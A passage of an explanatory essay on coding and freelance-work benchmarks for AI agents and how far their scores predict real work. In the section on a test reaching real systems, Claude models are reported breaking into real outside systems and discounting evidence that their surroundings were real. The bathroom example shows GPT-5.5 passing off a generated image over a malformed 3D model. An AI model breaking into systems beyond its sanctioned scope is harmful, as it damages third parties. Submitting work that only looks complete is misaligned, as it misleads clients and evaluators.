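The study also seems to clash with OpenAI's finding that the benchmark's tests reject many correct repairs. METR's maintainers looked at failed repairs for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. But the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI had looked specifically at tasks that a model often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. When a project's own tests are used for grading, they are likely to reject some correct repairs and accept some faulty ones. OpenAI explains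 that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. They can also miss mistakes in anything the original programmer got right without testing it.

### Building the maintainer's judgement into the score

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that tries to close this gap. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, explains that the grader combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Solutions that fail an essential criterion score zero, and others get a weighted score.

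Version 2.0 puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. An ordinary benchmark might test only the part the user mentioned.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
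| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The models rank in a similar order on the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but the gaps between their scores are very different. Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 5.8 points on the old version and by 16.5 on the new, stricter one. A lead can also disappear, as it did when SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

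Solutions can earn partial credit, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions. Maintainers also write the criteria before they see the agent's work, so the criteria can miss unexpected faults. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, could check the score by having maintainers blind-review a sample of high-scoring solutions, as METR did.

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, another new programming benchmark, which ranks the agents differently. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the central code from 48 published papers and asked agents to write something better. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon in 26 and Astra in 22. The difference between 26 and 22 could easily be chance, but Astra did not repeat the clear lead over Gemini that it had on FrontierCode. Improving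 on a known algorithm and fitting a change neatly into somebody else's project may be fairly separate skills.

Epoch AI studied 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's public Codex project from April 2025 to June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total. Unlike most benchmark solutions, this code had passed a real review. But the hours are AI estimates, and the study has no comparison group of similar people working without AI.

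### Paid freelance work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work, with 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

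Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, who work in groups of three and decide by majority. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because nearly every project failed when the benchmark began. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The best agent at the launch completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models:

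| Model | Share of projects completed | Equivalent number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

With 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 21%, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be chance. The improvement since the launch is too large to be chance, but not all of it comes from better models, because the testers also raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back for changes.

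These efforts to bring out the agents' abilities make the low scores more informative. An agent that had a full desktop, professional software and up to 24 hours, and still produced unacceptable work, probably couldn't do the job reliably. But there is no figure for how often a second professional would match the first. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of good human code, so a realistic maximum on the Remote Labor Index may be well below 100%.

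The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The testers adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the human evaluators passed 8.33%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a judge can fail. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, and a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge would catch the problem only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents often struggle to use. A judge that shares the agent's weaknesses will miss the faults the agent is most likely to produce.

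On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals had needed increased. This also contradicts an assumption behind time horizons, that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer. Agents finished some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. An employer therefore can't use a time horizon measured on programming or mathematics to predict which freelance jobs an agent will complete.

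### When a test reached real systems

Ability can also carry over from a test to real systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

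These cases show that models can break into real systems that nobody designed to be beaten, not only test systems that testers made artificially easy. They don't show how often the models would succeed, because an account of break-ins leaves out failed attempts. Real systems also vary greatly in how well their owners protect them.

Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A hacking score measures whether a model can break into systems, but testers need separate evidence about when it will do so.

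### Rankings carry over better than percentages

The designs support different conclusions:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model | Which scores rise and fall together | What the shared factor is |
| PACE | What a similar new model will probably score | Whether the score reflects the intended ability |
| Randomised trial | Whether access to AI changes how long people take | What the agent could do alone |
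| Merge study | Whether experts accept work that passes a benchmark | Whether the agent could fix the work after feedback |
| Remote Labor Index | How often an agent's finished work meets a professional standard | How it would do with a client answering questions |
| Incident account | That an ability works outside the test | How often it works |

Several results suggest that a score is better for ranking agents than for estimating how much work they can do. PACE usually puts two models in the right order. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index gave the newest models more than double the pass rates that human judges did, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. In METR's merge study, reviewers rejected about half of the solutions that had been scored as successes. An employer can reasonably expect an agent with a much higher programming score to be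 the better programmer, but shouldn't expect an agent that scores 60% to complete 60% of the company's programming tasks.

The results conflict most on how useful agents are. Developers in early 2025 lost time by using AI, and about a year later many of them refused to work without it. Better tools probably explain much of the change. The two findings also rest on different measures, since a developer may value an agent that does a dull job slowly while they work on something else. METR found that this overlap made it hard for some developers to report their time.

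None of these studies included ARC-AGI-3, so they provide no direct evidence of what Astra's 99.9% predicts. Researchers could get such evidence by testing models on both ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index. They would need models with a wide range of scores, because the best ones now all score close to 100% with the adapter. If ARC-AGI-3 scores improved predictions of which models complete the index's freelance projects, beyond what ordinary benchmark scores already predict, that would show some connection between the ability to work out unexplained games and paid work.
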